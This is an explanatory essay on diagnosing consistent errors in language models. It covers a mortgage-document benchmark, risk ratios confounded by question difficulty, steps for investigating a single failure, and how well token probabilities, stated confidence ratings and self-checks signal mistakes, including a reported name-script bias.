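Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, looked for consistent errors in a practical task. They tested seven models on 47 questions that a mortgage lender might ask about an applicant's bank statements and loan application. For each question and intended answer, they generated two sets of documents with different details. They then calculated how much more likely an error on the second version was after an error on the first:

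risk ratio = P(second wrong | first wrong) / P(second wrong | first right)

If errors on the two versions were unrelated, the ratio would be 1. It was far higher for every model, including these four:

| Model | Second wrong after first wrong | Second wrong after first right | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
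| Mistral Small 24B | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But differences in difficulty alone could produce ratios this large. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are easy and a model gets each version wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently. The other 20 per cent are hard, and it gets each version wrong 80 per cent of the time, also independently. Then

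P(first wrong) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20

P(both wrong) = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

After a first error, the chance of an error on the second try is 0.13 / 0.20 = 65 per cent. After a correct first answer, it is 0.07 / 0.80, or about 9 per cent. The risk ratio is 7.4, slightly above GPT-5.5's, even though the model in this example has no fixed false belief and may give a different wrong answer each time. The ratio is high because a first error makes it likely that the question is hard.

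The ratio is also a poor way to compare models. Mistral got the second version wrong 28.6 per cent of the time even after a correct first answer, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1 / 0.286, or 3.5. Its low ratio does not mean that its errors were more random than Gemini's.

The direction of the errors is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. On questions that asked for a list of transactions, Gemini included at least one wrong transaction in 36.7 per cent of its answers but never left out a right one. Difficulty alone would not make a model err in only one direction, although Gemini had more chances to add a wrong transaction than to miss a right one, because most transactions did not belong on the list. Toles and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 36 of Gemini's errors and attributed eight to gaps in its knowledge of the field. For example, it wrongly assumed that all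 wire transfers are international. They could separate false beliefs from difficulty more fully by checking whether the model makes the same mistake on both versions of a case.

### How to investigate a single failure

Suppose you tell a model, "The shop is going to fit a child seat to my bicycle. It's pouring with rain. Should I cycle there or take the bus?" It recommends the bus, which would leave the bicycle at home.

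The first step is to ask the question again in new conversations, at the temperature people normally use. Temperature 0 is less informative because it hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. If 20 answers are all wrong in the same way, you can be fairly confident that the model fails more than 86 per cent of the time. One wrong answer in 20 suggests chance, but even 20 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Wrong answers that differ from each other suggest guessing. Repeating some of the runs on another day or through another provider helps check for a server fault.

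The next step is to reword the question without changing the facts. If the error disappears, the original wording or an unusual token probably triggered it. If the error persists, the model may be failing systematically, but the question may also be ambiguous, so it helps to ask a few people to answer it before attributing the error to the model.

The next test changes the fact that decides the answer. If you only want to buy a helmet, the bus is a sensible choice. A model that recommends the bus in both cases isn't using the fact that the bicycle has to be at the shop. If it recommends cycling for the helmet and the bus for the child seat, the result is stranger, and the prompts are worth checking for mistakes. Minimal pairs and selectivity rely on the same reasoning, which you can also use to check correct answers.

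Changing the setting tests whether the failure is tied to a familiar scene. You could ask, "The garage is fitting a tow bar to my van, and traffic is terrible. Should I drive there or take the train?" If the model answers "drive", it can apply the requirement, and something about rain and bicycles probably caused the earlier failure. If it answers "train", you can ask directly whether the van has to be at the garage. A correct reply suggests that the model has the fact but doesn't use it. Wrong replies across several wordings suggest that the model lacks the fact or has a wrong causal belief. You can distinguish these by supplying the fact in the prompt and testing what else the wrong belief would predict.

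The last step is to give the same prompts to other models. If models from several companies make the same error, a common pattern in their training text is a likely cause, though an ambiguous question would have the same effect. If only one model fails, the cause is more likely to be its training or the service that runs it. If that model's weights are public, running the same version on two services can show which. None of the steps is conclusive alone, but a server fault, a missing fact and a misapplied pattern should produce different combinations of results.

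### Does confidence give a warning?

The probability a model gives to its own words is one possible measure of its confidence, and it would be a useful warning if it fell whenever a question was unfamiliar. Grover suggests that a post-trained model's answer is more likely to be correct if the average log-probability of its tokens is above −0.5, which means a typical probability above about 61 per cent per token. But this is based on tests of small or older models doing arithmetic, and the better of the two was right only 30 per cent of the time. The tests also didn't compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones.

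There is also reason to expect this signal to fail when a familiar pattern misleads a model. In the earlier calculation about a riddle with one word changed, the famous answer was wrong but still by far the most probable, because the pattern that caused the error also made the model confident. Low probabilities can help detect cases where a model spreads probability over several answers, but not confident mistakes like this one.

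Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. Toles and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each transaction they listed from 1 to 5, then kept only the transactions rated 5. The overall score rose for six of the seven models and fell for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 80.8 to 83.6 per cent, but GPT-5.5 gained only half a point, which could be chance.

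Some of the improvement may not come from the ratings. The standard prompt told models not to think out loud, while the new instructions asked them to do so and to state their assumptions. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 5 by trying several on Gemini. A comparison that had models state their assumptions but kept the low ratings would show how much the ratings helped.

In a separate experiment, Toles and colleagues tested the ratings against a spurious correlation. They added deposits from people with common names and asked which ones could be of foreign origin. Without ratings, Gemini never selected a deposit from someone with an English name but always selected those with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. A name alone doesn't show where money came from, so no deposit justified a rating of 5, which was supposed to require no assumptions.

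| Model | Names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, without ratings | The same names, rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's confidence ratings removed the error completely, Gemini's removed about half of it, and Kimi's didn't help. When the researchers wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet, Gemini no longer rated any of them 5, so its confidence depended on the script. Stated confidence can therefore help detect a spurious correlation in one model but not in another.

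Asking a model to check its own answer has a similar weakness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a condition, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it did. They also measured how often each model reproduced medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more often also made more of these errors, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, and the result doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But the same flaw in a model can produce a wrong answer and then lead the model to approve it, so a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

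Comparing a model's confidence on an unfamiliar question with its confidence on a familiar one may be more informative than looking at the first alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B strongly preferred walking over driving to a car wash 10 metres away, though less strongly than for a coffee shop at the same distance. The need to bring the car had affected the probabilities, but you could see this only by asking about the coffee shop as well.
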